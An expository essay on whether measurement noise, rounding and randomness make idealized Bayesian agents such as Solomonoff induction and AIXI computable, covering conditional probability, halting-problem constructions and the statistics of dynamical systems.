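# Whether noise and bounded precision make idealized Bayesian agents computable

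## Bayesian agents and the kinds of uncomputability

A Bayesian agent is an idealized decision-maker that represents its uncertainty by probabilities. It starts from a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability before any evidence. After every observation it conditions, shifting probability towards the hypotheses that predicted what it observed. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward. Statisticians, economists and AI researchers use such agents as a standard of good reasoning. But some of the probabilities such an agent needs are uncomputable, meaning that no computer program can produce them, however long it runs. Real instruments have measurement error, and real computers round their numbers. So the uncomputability might come only from the exactness of the ideal, in which case a little noise or rounding would remove it.

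A machine prints a string of 0s and 1s, and a Bayesian agent gives probability 1/2 to each of two hypotheses: each bit is a fair coin flip, or each bit has a 0.75 chance of being a 1. Before each bit, the agent can buy a ticket that costs 0.65 and pays 1 if the bit is a 1. The chance that the first bit is a 1 is the average of 0.5 and 0.75, or 0.625, so the agent declines. The machine then prints a 1. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability it gave to this outcome, which yields 1/4 and 3/8, and rescales these to 0.4 and 0.6 so that they add up to one. The chance of another 1 is now 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.65, exactly the ticket's price, so buying and declining are equally good. After a second 1, the probability of the biased hypothesis rises to 9/13 and the chance of a third 1 to about 0.673, so the agent buys.

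All of this is arithmetic on a few fractions. The computation gets harder when the agent has infinitely many hypotheses, observes a real number with endless digits, or needs to know what a system does in the very long run.

### What a program can and cannot compute

The standard example of an uncomputable problem is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly in every case. The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* starts by supposing that such a program, the tester, exists. Every program is assigned a number, and a new program takes a number x and runs the tester on program x with input x. If the tester reports that program x runs forever, the new program stops. Otherwise it loops forever. The new program has a number too, and on that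 number it stops exactly when the tester reports that it does not. Logicians call this kind of argument diagonalization. It defeats a given computable rule by building a computable case that does the opposite of what the rule predicts.

From here on, "program n halts" means that program n stops when its input is the number n.

A single real number can encode the same question. A real number is computable if a program can output an approximation guaranteed to meet any requested accuracy. The numbers π, e and √2 are all computable. Now let h be the sum of 4⁻ⁿ over every n for which program n halts. In base 4, the nth digit of h is 1 if program n halts and 0 if it does not, so a program that computed h would solve the halting problem. In *Computing over the Reals*, Braverman and Cook (2008) build a similar number by encoding which Diophantine equations (polynomial equations in whole numbers)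 are solvable, another question that no program can decide.

A program can still approximate h from below. It runs all the programs side by side and, each time one halts, adds that program's term to a running total. The total approaches h and never exceeds it, but the procedure can't bound the remaining error. If program 3 is still running after a billion steps, it may halt later and add another 1/64, or it may never halt. A value is called lower semicomputable if a program can approach it from below in this way, even without a bound on the error.

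Some values are only limit computable, which is a weaker condition. A value is limit computable if a program's successive guesses converge to it, possibly from both sides and with no known rate. An example is whether exactly one of programs m and n halts. A program can guess "no" at first, switch to "yes" when one of the two halts, and switch back to "no" if the other halts as well. The guesses settle on the right answer, but no program can determine in general whether the last switch has already happened.

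The arithmetical hierarchy ranks kinds of uncomputability by the logical form of a question. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2017) use it to measure how far idealized agents are from being computable. Questions with a single "there is", such as "There is a step at which program n halts", make up the level Σ⁰₁. Their negations, such as "At every step, program n is still running", make up Π⁰₁. A question that can be written in both forms belongs to Δ⁰₁, and a program can decide it by searching for a yes and a no at the same time. Each further alternation of "there is" and "for every" moves a question up one level. A program with access to a halting oracle, an imaginary device that answers every halting question correctly, could decide every question in Δ⁰₂.

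| Level | What a program can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Δ⁰₁ (computable) | Answer and stop | Does program n halt within a thousand steps? |
| Σ⁰₁ (lower semicomputable) | Confirm every yes, but not every no | Does program n halt? |
| Δ⁰₂ (limit computable) | Make guesses that settle on the answer at an unknown time | Does exactly one of programs m and n halt? |
| Δ⁰₃ | Without a halting oracle, not even that | Does program n stop on every possible input? |

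### Why a computable function has no jumps

An observation such as a temperature is a real number, and a program can read only finitely many of its digits before it has to answer. Braverman and Cook therefore count a function f as computable if a program with access to better and better approximations of x can output f(x) to any requested accuracy. Their example is eˣ for x between −1 and 1. To compute eˣ to within 2⁻ⁿ, it is enough to know x to within 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺⁴⁾ and add up the first n + 1 terms of the usual series. A more accurate answer requires a more accurate input, but the input accuracy required is always finite and known.

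The step function, which equals 0 for negative x and 1 from zero upwards, is simple to define but not computable under this scheme. Suppose that x is exactly 0. The program receives approximations such as 0.000000, and after finitely many of them it must output a number within 1/3 of the right answer, which is 1. But the same approximations also fit some tiny negative x, for which the right answer is 0. The program would give the same output for both inputs, and no number is within 1/3 of both 0 and 1. The argument works at any jump, so a computable function must be continuous wherever a program computes it.

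Some continuous functions are also uncomputable, such as the constant function whose value is always h. And a jump does not always matter in practice. Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010) point out in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* that a program can reliably apply the step function to a random draw from a bell curve, because the probability that the draw is exactly zero is zero.

### Solomonoff's prior

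The agent with the ticket can learn only what its two hypotheses allow. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior broad enough to cover every pattern that a computer could generate. Take a universal machine U, meaning a computer that can run any program, and let it read its program one bit at a time and print its output one bit at a time, with no way to erase. Now feed it coin flips. The Solomonoff prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x:

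$$M(x) = \sum_{p \,:\, U(p)\text{ begins with } x} 2^{-|p|}$$

Here |p| is the length of program p in bits, and 2 to the power −|p| is the chance that the coin flips produce p. The sum runs over minimal programs, which would no longer print x if any bits were cut from the end. A ten-bit program contributes about a thousandth and a twenty-bit program about a millionth, so strings with short programs get most of the probability.

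M is lower semicomputable because a computer can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding the weight of each one once it has printed x. M is also a semimeasure, which means that the probabilities of the continuations x0 and x1 can add up to less than the probability of x. This happens because some programs print x and then run forever without printing another bit, so they count towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1). Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example in which the strings 0 and 1 each get probability 1/4, so half of the total is lost before the first bit. Some researchers have interpreted the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for that, and it seems safer to treat the loss as a by-product of including programs that stall.

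M predicts well because of a property called dominance. One can also write M as a Bayesian mixture of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, and a mixture gives every string at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that each of its hypotheses gives it. That is, M(x) ≥ w(ν)·ν(x) for every such hypothesis ν and every string x, where the weight w(ν) does not depend on x. The ticket-buying agent's mixture has the same property, with two hypotheses weighted 1/2 each. The biased hypothesis gives the string 11 a probability of 9/16, and the mixture gives it 13/32, which is more than half of that.

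Dominance puts an upper bound on regret, which is a predictor's total logarithmic loss minus that of a rival predictor, measured in bits. The logarithmic loss on each bit is −log₂ of the probability the predictor gave to the bit that occurred, and over a whole string these losses add up to −log₂ of the probability it gave to the string. Sterkenburg (2026) shows in *Solomonoff Induction* that the regret of a mixture against any of its hypotheses is therefore at most −log₂ of that hypothesis's weight. In the example, the mixture's total loss is about 0.47 bits greater than the biased hypothesis's after two 1s, and the difference cannot exceed one bit on any string.

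Solomonoff's convergence theorem follows from this. If a computable probability distribution μ generates the data, then the predictions of M converge to those of μ with probability one. The sum over all time of the expected squared differences between their predictions is finite, with a bound proportional to the length of the shortest program for μ. Because the sum is finite, the differences must shrink to zero.

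To predict the next bit, however, an agent needs the ratio M(x1)/M(x). A program can approximate the numerator and denominator from below, but the ratio may rise or fall as these approximations improve. Leike and Hutter prove that these predictions are limit computable but not lower semicomputable. They also hold that any ideal of a perfect agent should be at least limit computable, because someone can then run the approximation for as long as they like and use the latest guess. Sterkenburg doubts that this helps much, because a forecaster has to stop the approximation at some point to issue a forecast. If a program decides when to stop, the procedure is computable, and no computable predictor is universal. If no program can decide when to stop, the ideal was never attainable. The objection seems right, and it is a good reason to look for versions of these agents that are computable, not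 just limit computable.

### AIXI

AIXI is the agent that picks the action with the highest expected reward under a Solomonoff-style mixture of environments. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes it in one line, for an agent that lives through m rounds and is now in round k:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[\, r_k + \cdots + r_m \,\right] \sum_{q \,:\, U(q,\, a_1 \ldots a_m) \,=\, o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-|q|}$$

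In each round the agent takes an action a, and the environment returns an observation o and a reward r. The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum covers every program q that would respond to the actions with exactly these observations and rewards, and weights each program by its length, as in M. AIXI conditions on the history so far by excluding programs that contradict it. The bracket adds up the reward from now until the end of the agent's life. The alternating sums and maxima go through the rounds in order, averaging over what the environment might send and selecting the best action in response to each possibility. Like the ticket-buying agent, AIXI has a prior, conditions on what it observes and chooses an action, but it considers every program instead of two hypotheses.

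*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, calls this framework "our current best understood formal asymptotic limit of machine intelligence" and uses it as an upper bound on superintelligent systems. The bound holds on average over all computable environments, weighted toward simpler ones, so it may not hold in a particular one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adds that AIXI may never converge to acting optimally if its prior is badly chosen. Genewein and colleagues also note that AIXI considers only computable environments but is itself uncomputable, so its hypotheses don't include a world that contains AIXI.

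Unlike a pure predictor, AIXI must also choose between actions, and it may be unable to recognize when two are tied. In the ticket example, exact arithmetic revealed the tie at 0.65, but AIXI would have only converging estimates of each action's value. If two actions have exactly the same value, the order of their estimates may keep changing forever. For an agent that lives forever and discounts later rewards, Leike and Hutter find that the expected rewards are limit computable, but their best general upper bound for the exactly optimal choice is Δ⁰₃.

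### Three sources of uncomputability

These examples are uncomputable for different reasons, which matter more than their level on the ladder. The step function is uncomputable because it jumps, and near the jump no finite reading of the input determines the output. A conditional distribution, meaning the probabilities of one quantity given the observed value of another, can jump too. Two thermometer readings that agree to a hundred decimal places might then warrant quite different conclusions.

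The number h is uncomputable because it depends on a limit over infinite time. Running a program for finitely many steps can show that it halts, but not that it will run forever. The long-run statistics of a physical system involve the same kind of limit, since they describe where the system spends its time over an endless run, and a simulation covers only a finite part of that run.

The remaining source of uncomputability is a class of hypotheses that no program can list. An agent that considers every computable rule that always gives an answer has such a class, as Sterkenburg shows by diagonalization. If a program could list all these rules as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, then the rule g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would also be computable and always give an answer, yet it would differ from every rule on the list. The same obstacle applies to computable probability distributions.

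Solomonoff's prior, M, avoids this problem by including programs that stall. Once fₙ(n) may have no value, the contradiction disappears, and a program can list the whole enlarged class. But Wyeth and Hutter note that no algorithm can then identify which programs in the class compute true probability distributions, so the defective ones have to stay. Evaluating M therefore requires a limit over infinite time, since it involves waiting for programs that may never print another bit.

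### Where noise can enter

Independent noise is random error added to a quantity and unrelated to everything else in the model. It replaces the step function with a function that a program can compute everywhere. If bell-curve noise of size σ is added to x, the chance that the noisy value is zero or more rises smoothly from near 0 to near 1 as x passes zero, and is exactly 1/2 at x = 0.

Uncomputability that comes from the halting problem, by contrast, can survive both noise and rounding. Suppose that an oracle's answer to "does program n halt?" passes through a noisy channel that flips it with chance η = 0.1. The probability of receiving "yes" is then 0.9 if program n halts and 0.1 if it does not. A program that could compute this probability for every n, even with a rounding tolerance of δ = 0.1, would still solve the halting problem. Noise or rounding may therefore remove one source of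 uncomputability and leave another, so each idealized agent must be analyzed separately. For an agent that acts, rounding can also mean a tolerance ε on expected reward, which lets the agent choose any action whose expected reward is within ε of the best.

Where the randomness enters also matters. If an agent controls a room's heating using a slightly inaccurate thermometer, the noise affects the agent's evidence but not how the room behaves. Ackerman and colleagues prove that this kind of noise makes conditioning on a real-valued measurement computable if the noise has a bounded, computable probability density.

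If random draughts change the temperature itself, the noise is in the world's dynamics. Each disturbance carries over into the next state and gradually erases the fine detail of earlier states. Braverman and Cook give the example of a coin toss, whose outcome is practically impossible to simulate because it depends so sensitively on the throw. That sensitivity also means that small disturbances make the odds fifty-fifty, which is easy to compute. However, this kind of noise does not make a list of hypotheses easier to write. Hutter observes that a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones, so AIXI's prior already includes noisy worlds.

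Finally, the agent might flip a coin to decide whether to turn the heating on. Its thermometer and its room can then both be exact. The coin matters when something else in the world is trying to predict the agent, because a program can predict every move of a deterministic agent by simulating it, but no simulation can predict how a fair coin will land.

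## Conditioning on a real-valued measurement

After each bit, the ticket-buying agent rescaled its probabilities by dividing by the probability of the bit it had just seen. If a thermometer gives a temperature to infinitely many digits, every exact reading has probability zero, and the same step divides zero by zero. In 1933 Andrei Kolmogorov proposed the definition that mathematicians still use. It treats the conditional distribution as a function of the reading, and requires only that this function average out correctly over every set of readings. Changing the function at one reading changes none of these averages, so the definition does not settle what the agent should believe after the reading it actually has. Requiring the function to be continuous at that reading settles this, because any two versions that are continuous there must agree there, provided that readings close to it can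 occur.

Ackerman and colleagues show that no single program can compute conditional distributions for every model from which a program can generate random examples using coin flips. (This class excludes universal priors such as Solomonoff's, which are uncomputable even before conditioning.) In their simplest example, jumps make the conditional distribution uncomputable. Their main example doesn't depend on jumps, and it matters more for the question of noise.

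### A conditional distribution that jumps everywhere

Suppose someone flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, they pick a fraction between 0 and 1 from a list that contains each fraction once, taking the first with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on. If it lands tails, they pick a real number uniformly between 0 and 1, which will be irrational with probability one. For an observer who sees only the number, the probability of heads is 1 if the number is rational and 0 if it is irrational.

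Every interval contains numbers of both kinds, so this function is discontinuous everywhere. No program can compute it, for the same reason that no program can compute the step function at zero.

A program can still approximate the answer closely in this example. It can answer "heads" when the number is extremely close to one of the first 21 fractions on the list and "tails" otherwise. Ackerman and colleagues show that the average error of such a rule is less than one in two million, and using more of the list reduces it further. One could also have the computer store each number with a label that records whether it is rational. But Roy (2011), in *Computability, inference and modeling in probabilistic programming*, a doctoral thesis that covers the same results, points out that multiplication is no longer computable with such labels.

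### Hiding the halting problem in the digits

The main construction is easiest to follow with one program first. For any program m, a fair coin decides whether to run m or a second program that plainly loops forever. While the chosen program runs, a sampler writes down a real number X between 0 and 1, one binary digit per step. Each digit is a fair coin flip, except that if the program halts at step k, digit k + 1 is 0 with probability 2/3. Writing the first hundred digits takes at most 99 steps of simulation, so X is easy to sample whether or not the program ever halts.

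If the program halts at step k, the biased digit, digit k + 1, divides the interval from 0 to 1 into cells of width 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾. The density of X is 4/3 on the cells where that digit is 0 and 2/3 on the cells where it is 1. A halt at step 3, for example, gives sixteen cells. A later halt gives narrower cells with the same two densities. If the program never halts, the density is 1 everywhere.

If we condition on an exact reading x, the probability that program m was running is p/(p + 1), where p is the density at x under program m, because the two programs were equally likely at the start. This probability is 1/2 if program m never halts, and 4/7 or 2/5 if it does. A general conditioning program would therefore solve the halting problem, even if it rounded its answers to within δ = 0.03, because 1/2 would still be distinguishable from both 4/7 and 2/5.

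Ackerman and colleagues pack all programs into one model. They draw a number N with probability (4/5)·5⁻ⁿ for each n from 0 upwards, so that program 0 has probability 0.8, program 1 has 0.16 and program 2 has 0.032. They run program N and generate X as before. Writing p(x|n) for the density of X under program n, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(N = n \mid X = x) = \frac{p(x \mid n)\, 5^{-n}}{\sum_{m} p(x \mid m)\, 5^{-m}}$$

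Each density is 2/3, 1 or 4/3, so if we multiply the sum in the denominator by 3, each program contributes 2, 3 or 4 times a power of 1/5. These contributions are the base-5 digits of the total, and a digit of 3 means that the program never halts. For example, if x is 1/3, which is 0.010101… in binary, and program 0 halts at step 1, program 1 never halts and program 2 halts at step 2, then the total begins 2.34 in base 5. Program 0 contributes the 2 because it makes a 0 more likely in the second binary place, where x has a 1. Program 1 contributes the 3 because it never halts. Program 2 contributes the 4 because it makes a 0 more likely in the third place, where x has a 0.

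Since 0s and 1s never occur, sums with different first digits are at least half a unit apart. A good enough approximation therefore determines the first digit, a better one determines the second, and so on. Because the sum appears in the denominator for every n, the probability of a single fixed value of N is enough to encode which programs halt.

A conditioning program might fail at some readings of total probability zero, and 1/3 could be one of them. Roy's proof does not rely on any particular reading. It runs the program on one finite string of digits after another until an answer is precise enough to decide the matter. Each string covers a whole interval of readings, so the answer cannot be due to the exceptional ones.

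This failure is more serious than the one in the rational-or-irrational example. Ackerman and colleagues prove that no program computes the conditional distribution on any set of readings with total probability above 5/6, and that no program can make the average error as small as requested. A program with a halting oracle could compute the distribution, though. Roy adds that conditioning is never much harder than this at well-behaved readings, where one can condition on X lying in a small interval around x and let the interval shrink. A program can compute the answer for each interval, and these answers converge to the right one, so the conditional distribution is limit computable there.

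The conditional probabilities remain uncomputable even without the jumps in density from 4/3 to 2/3 at the edges of the cells. Ackerman and colleagues remove these jumps by joining the cells with smooth ramps that take up a quarter of the interval. The conditional probabilities then have derivatives of every order at every reading, but they are still uncomputable because the other three quarters keep densities of exactly 4/3 and 2/3. The cause is the same limit over infinite time that made the number h uncomputable. At any finite resolution, a stretch of the density that looks flat may contain ripples too fine to detect.

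Ackerman and colleagues also consider a conditioning program that outputs only true statements, such as "the probability of heads is above 0.2", and otherwise outputs nothing. For any such program, any computable model and any computable reading x, they find another description of the same model for which the program never outputs an informative statement about x.

The proof relies on the fact that a program can read only finite approximations of a model. Any finite approximation is consistent with a tiny extra lump of probability, say one part in a trillion, exactly at x. If the rest of the model gives x probability zero, the lump alone determines the conditional distribution there. The new description runs the conditioning program on itself, which a 1938 theorem of Stephen Kleene's allows, and outputs the original approximations as long as no statement appears. If one did appear, the description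 would switch to a model with a lump that made the statement false. But the conditioning program outputs only true statements, so none ever appears, and the description always matches the original model. Each such description is built to defeat one particular conditioning program, and a statistician is unlikely to write one by accident.

### Why noise makes conditioning computable

Let U be the exact quantity, V whatever the agent wants to know, and E an error independent of both. The agent sees the reading X = U + E. Ackerman and colleagues showed that if a program can sample U, V and E, and if E has a bounded, computable density p_E, then the conditional distribution of U and V given X is computable. This holds even if the conditional distribution given U itself is not computable.

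The proof is short. If the exact quantity is u, a reading of x requires an error of x − u, which has density p_E(x − u). Because E is independent of V, this holds whatever V is. For any event B about V, Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(V \in B \mid X = x) = \frac{\int_{v \in B} p_E(x-u)\, dP(u,v)}{\int p_E(x-u)\, dP(u,v)}$$

The denominator is the average of p_E(x − U) over random draws of U from the model. To compute it, a program can go through longer and longer strings of coin flips, run the sampler on each and add up the results. If p_E never exceeds M, and the strings on which the sampler has not yet produced a precise enough u have total probability r, those strings can change the average by at most rM, so the program can bound the error in its running total. The numerator can be computed the same way, provided the draws land exactly on the boundary of B with probability zero. Events of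 this kind determine the whole distribution. For bell-curve noise, the denominator is always positive, so the program can divide by it.

In the first example, suppose the list of fractions begins with 1/2 and the reading has bell-curve noise with σ = 0.01. A reading of 0.5 now makes heads at least 95 percent likely, and digits far down the expansion make almost no difference. The trick with the lump also stops working, because noise spreads a lump of one part in a trillion over a width of about 0.01, where it adds only about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ to the density.

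All the conditions on the noise matter. An error that depended on N could itself introduce the ripple. The error must also have a density. Suppose instead that it is always exactly +0.01 or −0.01, with equal chances. The density of the reading is then the average of two copies of the ripple, shifted 0.02 apart. They would cancel only if 0.02 were an odd number of half-periods of the ripple, which would require 2ᵏ to be a multiple of 25. No power of 2 is a multiple of 25, so part of every ripple survives, and conditioning on the reading would still solve the halting problem.

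Bell-curve noise, by contrast, removes fine ripples almost completely. Averaging a wave over bell-curve noise of size σ multiplies its height by exp(−2π²σ²/P²), where P is the wave's period. The ripple of a program that halts at step k has period 2⁻ᵏ, so its main wave shrinks by a factor of

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2 4^k}$$

The sharper components of the ripple have shorter periods and shrink faster. For σ = 0.01 and readings well inside the interval, the heights are as follows.

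| Program halts at step | Cell width | Height of ripple, exact reading | Height of ripple, noisy reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/16 | 0.333 | 0.332 |
| 4 | 1/32 | 0.333 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1/64 | 0.333 | 0.056 |
| 6 | 1/128 | 0.333 | 0.00013 |
| 7 | 1/256 | 0.333 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

We can therefore compute the conditional distribution by running each program for about seven steps and treating those still running as if they never halt. The error in the density is then less than 10⁻⁵⁰. Within a few multiples of σ of 0 or 1, where the interval cuts the ripple off, the ripple's height only halves with each further step, so the calculation takes longer, but a program can still bound the error.

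Roy compares this to a result of Hartley and Shannon in information theory. A noiseless channel that transmits real numbers has infinite capacity, because the digits of a single number can encode an endless message. Bell-curve noise makes the capacity finite. With σ = 0.01, a reading carries roughly the first seven binary digits of X, which fits the seven steps.

The noise does not help the agent find out which programs halt. If program m halts at step 20, an exact reading multiplies its odds against a looping program by 4/3 or 2/3. A noisy reading multiplies them by a number that differs from 1 only after more than 900 million decimal places, so the agent is left with almost exactly its prior odds. Noise makes conditioning computable by removing from the reading the information that no program could extract.

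### How small the noise would have to be

As σ shrinks towards zero, the noisy conditional distribution converges to the exact one. But Ackerman and colleagues show that no program can compute, from a desired accuracy, how small σ has to be. Adding a tiny amount of noise and accepting a small error is therefore not a general way to compute the exact answer.

In the main construction, with noise of size σ, only the ripples of programs that halt within about log₂(1/σ) steps are visible. If one of the first ten programs halts after a million steps, its ripple appears only once σ is around 2 to the power of minus one million, which is a decimal point followed by some 300,000 zeros. A program that could compute a small enough σ for any accuracy could be used to solve the halting problem. To decide whether program n halts, one could choose an accuracy fine enough to detect its ripple, run program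 n for slightly more than log₂(1/σ) steps, and conclude that it never halts if it is still running. A suitable σ exists for every accuracy, but it depends on halting times, which no computable function bounds.

Freer, Roy and Tenenbaum (2012), in *Towards Common-Sense Reasoning via Conditional Simulation*, conclude that, in practice, noisy measurements cannot reliably stand in for noiseless ones. They are not much troubled by this, since many models in use already assume independent noise in their measurements. Their simplest case is an error spread evenly between −σ and σ. Reading x then amounts to learning that the exact quantity lies within σ of x. That event has positive probability, so a program can draw examples from the model and keep those that satisfy it. But an even spread has sharp ends and damps ripples less well than a bell curve. With σ = 0.01, bell-curve noise shrinks a ripple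 to a height of about 0.00013 at step 6, while evenly spread noise may take until step 16 to shrink it that far.

In *Daniel Roy on probabilistic programming and AI*, an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Roy takes the broader view that in a world subject to noise, "it seems that many theoretical obstructions melt away". The corollary supports this well for a single measurement of a physical quantity, but the claim is harder to accept when the agent can measure again.

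### Repeated readings and endless data

Suppose the agent reads the same U many times, with fresh bell-curve noise each time. The average of n readings is equivalent to one reading with noise of size σ/√n. With σ = 0.01, ten thousand readings are equivalent to one with noise of size 0.0001, and they reveal programs that halt within about 13 steps instead of seven. Each further step takes four times as many readings. Recovering half the height of the ripple of a program that halts at step 20 would take about two billion. Conditioning is still computable after any finite number of readings, but an infinite series of readings determines U exactly, which makes conditioning uncomputable again.

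In 1988 Daniel Osherson, Michael Stob and Scott Weinstein had already studied learners that also receive endless data, in this case a stream of symbols drawn at random from a hidden set. After each symbol the learner guesses a program that lists the set, and it succeeds if it eventually settles on one correct program. A Bayesian learner always guesses a program that is most probable given the stream so far. They constructed a problem that no computable Bayesian learner can solve, although some uncomputable Bayesian learner and some computable non-Bayesian learner can.

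Roy treats the problem as one of conditioning. The stream soon reveals a number n, which leaves at most two candidates for the hidden set. The larger candidate contains one extra symbol, C, if program n halts on more than two inputs. Otherwise the two candidates are the same set. When they differ, a stream from the larger set will eventually contain a C, but no finite stretch without a C rules out the larger set. The conditional distribution given the whole stream therefore jumps, much as it did between rational and irrational numbers. Roy describes it as discontinuous everywhere, but the argument produces jumps only at streams without a C. These streams have positive probability, so no program can compute the conditional distribution.

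When the two candidates are the same set, the computable Bayesian learner in the 1988 paper can switch forever between two programs that both list that set. To know that it may stop switching, it would have to determine whether program n halts on more than two inputs, and no program can do this in general. Roy notes that the failure depends on how one defines success. The same learner would count as solving the problem under a more lenient definition that Osherson, Stob and Weinstein had also described, so the result is weaker evidence against computable Bayesian agents than it first appears.

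Noise in the symbols would not remove the jumps. If the agent misread each symbol with some small chance η, every stream would contain some Cs, but over an infinite stream C would still be more frequent when the larger set was the true one. No finite stretch of the stream determines that long-run frequency.

Others have found similar limitations. Martin and Osherson (1995), in *A note on the use of probabilities by mechanical learners*, conclude that a machine that learns from coin tosses should not always compute the conditional probability of the hypothesis in question. Belot (2024), in *Mechanical Turkeys*, finds that computable Bayesian learners can imitate powerful learners of other kinds, but that when they do, they generally cannot become highly confident of their predictions as the data grow, or use priors that incorporate everything relevant they know.

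### Other cases in which conditioning is computable

Noise is one of several conditions that make conditioning computable. Ackerman and colleagues give three others, which together explain much of why statisticians rarely run into the problem.

If the data are discrete, each possible observation has positive probability, and conditioning is ordinary division, which a program can carry out if it can tell the possible values apart. This covers any instrument with a digital display. Suppose a display shows the first m binary digits of X and discards the rest. A program that halts at step k affects only digit k + 1, so simulating m − 1 steps is enough to compute the conditional distribution exactly. Rounding the reading therefore works as well as adding noise to it, whereas rounding the final probabilities to within δ still requires solving the halting problem. As with noise, though, no program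 can work out how many digits the display would need for the answer to come close to the one for an exact reading.

Conditioning is also computable if, for each value of the hidden quantity, the reading has a positive, bounded density that a program can compute. The noise corollary is a special case, because adding E gives the reading such a density. In the main construction, the density is positive and never exceeds 4/3, but no program can compute it for every n. Freer and colleagues judge that computable densities cover most models in statistical practice, especially those with finitely many parameters.

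The remaining case is an exchangeable sequence, a series of random quantities whose probability doesn't depend on their order. Take an urn with one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The chance of red on the next draw depends on how many reds have been drawn, but not on when. After two reds and a black, in any order, the chance is 3/5. A theorem Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s implies that the urn behaves exactly like a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. Freer and Roy proved a computable version, which turns a program that generates an exchangeable sequence into one that generates the hidden bias, or more generally the hidden distribution behind the sequence. The new program can also compute what the observations imply about that distribution, often in models where no density exists.

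### Computable does not mean fast

None of these results limits how long the computation takes. The most direct way to condition is to draw examples from the model and discard those that do not match the data. Freer and colleagues illustrate this with a random whole number from 1 to 180 that must be divisible by 2, 3 and 5. One number in thirty qualifies, so the method needs about thirty draws. In the MIRI interview, Roy points out that the running time is inversely proportional to the probability of the data, which usually falls exponentially as data points accumulate. Twenty independent observations, each with a probability of one in thirty, would take more than 10²⁹ draws. The method is also slower with more precise instruments. If X is uniform and the error is spread evenly between −σ and σ, about one draw in fifty matches a reading when σ = 0.01, but only about one in 500,000 does when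 σ is a millionth. Modern probabilistic programming systems use much better methods, but if a standard assumption of cryptography is correct, no method is fast on every model.

This barrier assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that a computer can evaluate quickly but cannot efficiently invert. Suppose S is a random string of n bits and we observe f(S), for a one-way function f. Given f(S), S is uniformly distributed over the strings that f maps to that value. A program can compute this distribution by trying all 2ⁿ strings, since there are finitely many. But a fast algorithm for sampling from it would also invert f quickly. Ackerman and colleagues trace this observation to work by Ben-David, Chor, Goldreich and Luby in 1992. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, so this barrier depends on an unproven assumption, unlike the ones that rest on the halting problem.

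Noise does not remove this barrier in general. Suppose a channel flips each bit sent to the agent with some small probability η. If the sender encodes f(S) with an error-correcting code, the agent can still recover it almost every time. With a fast method of conditioning on the noisy bits, one could then invert f quickly by encoding the value to be inverted, flipping a few bits at random, and sampling S from the conditional distribution.

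## The long-run statistics of a noisy dynamical system

Unlike errors in a thermometer, draughts in a room disturb the temperature itself, so they change the room's long-run behaviour. The usual model is a dynamical system, which consists of a set of states and a rule f that turns each state into the next. For example, the states can be the numbers from 0 to 1, with f(x) = 4x(1 − x). A trajectory that starts at 0.3 moves to 0.84, then to 0.5376, then to about 0.994. Small differences double at each step on average, so a trajectory that starts at 0.3000001 bears no relation to the first after about 25 steps.

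The statistics are much more stable. From almost every starting point, the trajectory spends one third of its time below 1/4 in the long run. The distribution that gives these long-run shares is an invariant measure, meaning that if we draw the state from it, the next state has the same distribution. The rule maps 0 and 3/4 to themselves, so a distribution that puts all its probability on either point is also invariant. So is a fifty-fifty mixture of those two distributions, but it only averages two separate behaviours. An invariant measure is ergodic if it is not a mixture of other invariant measures. It is physical if it describes the long-run statistics of trajectories from a set of starting points with positive total length, so that a randomly chosen start has some chance of being in that set. The point masses at 0 and 3/4 are ergodic but not physical, because nearby trajectories move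 away from both points.

If a system has been running for a long time before a Bayesian agent first sees it, the physical measure is a natural prior for its current state. The agent can use this prior if the measure is computable, meaning that a program can compute the average, under the measure, of any computable function of the state. For f(x) = 4x(1 − x), the measure is computable because its density has a formula, 1/(π√(x(1 − x))). For other rules that look just as simple, no program can compute the measure.

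### Computable rules with uncomputable statistics

Galatolo, Hoyrup and Rojas (2009), in *Dynamics and abstract computability*, give a simple example that works with any number that is lower semicomputable but not computable. One such number is h, whose base-4 digits record which programs halt. Let hᵢ be the running total after i steps of approximating h from below, and define a rule on the interval from 0 to 1 by

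$$T(x) = \sum_{i \geq 1} 2^{-i} \max(x, h_i)$$

A program can compute T, because the terms after the first fifty change the result by less than 2⁻⁵⁰. T moves the state up if x is below h, because some hᵢ is then greater than x, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Every trajectory that starts below h therefore climbs towards h, and the point mass at h is a physical measure that no program can compute.

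This system also has computable invariant measures, such as the point mass at 1/2. Every computable rule that maps the interval continuously to itself has at least one, because a program can approximate a fixed point by repeatedly halving the interval. A rule on a circle may have no fixed point, and Galatolo and colleagues construct a computable one with no computable invariant measure.

Their rule needs a set of points that includes no computable number. We can get such a set by running all programs side by side. When program n outputs a number labelled as accurate to within 8⁻ⁿ, we cover that number with an interval of width 4 × 8⁻ⁿ. Every computable number ends up covered, but the intervals have a total length of at most 4/7, so much of the circle stays uncovered. The rule pushes covered points clockwise, towards the next uncovered point, and leaves uncovered points where they are. The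 push is weaker in intervals found later, which keeps the rule computable.

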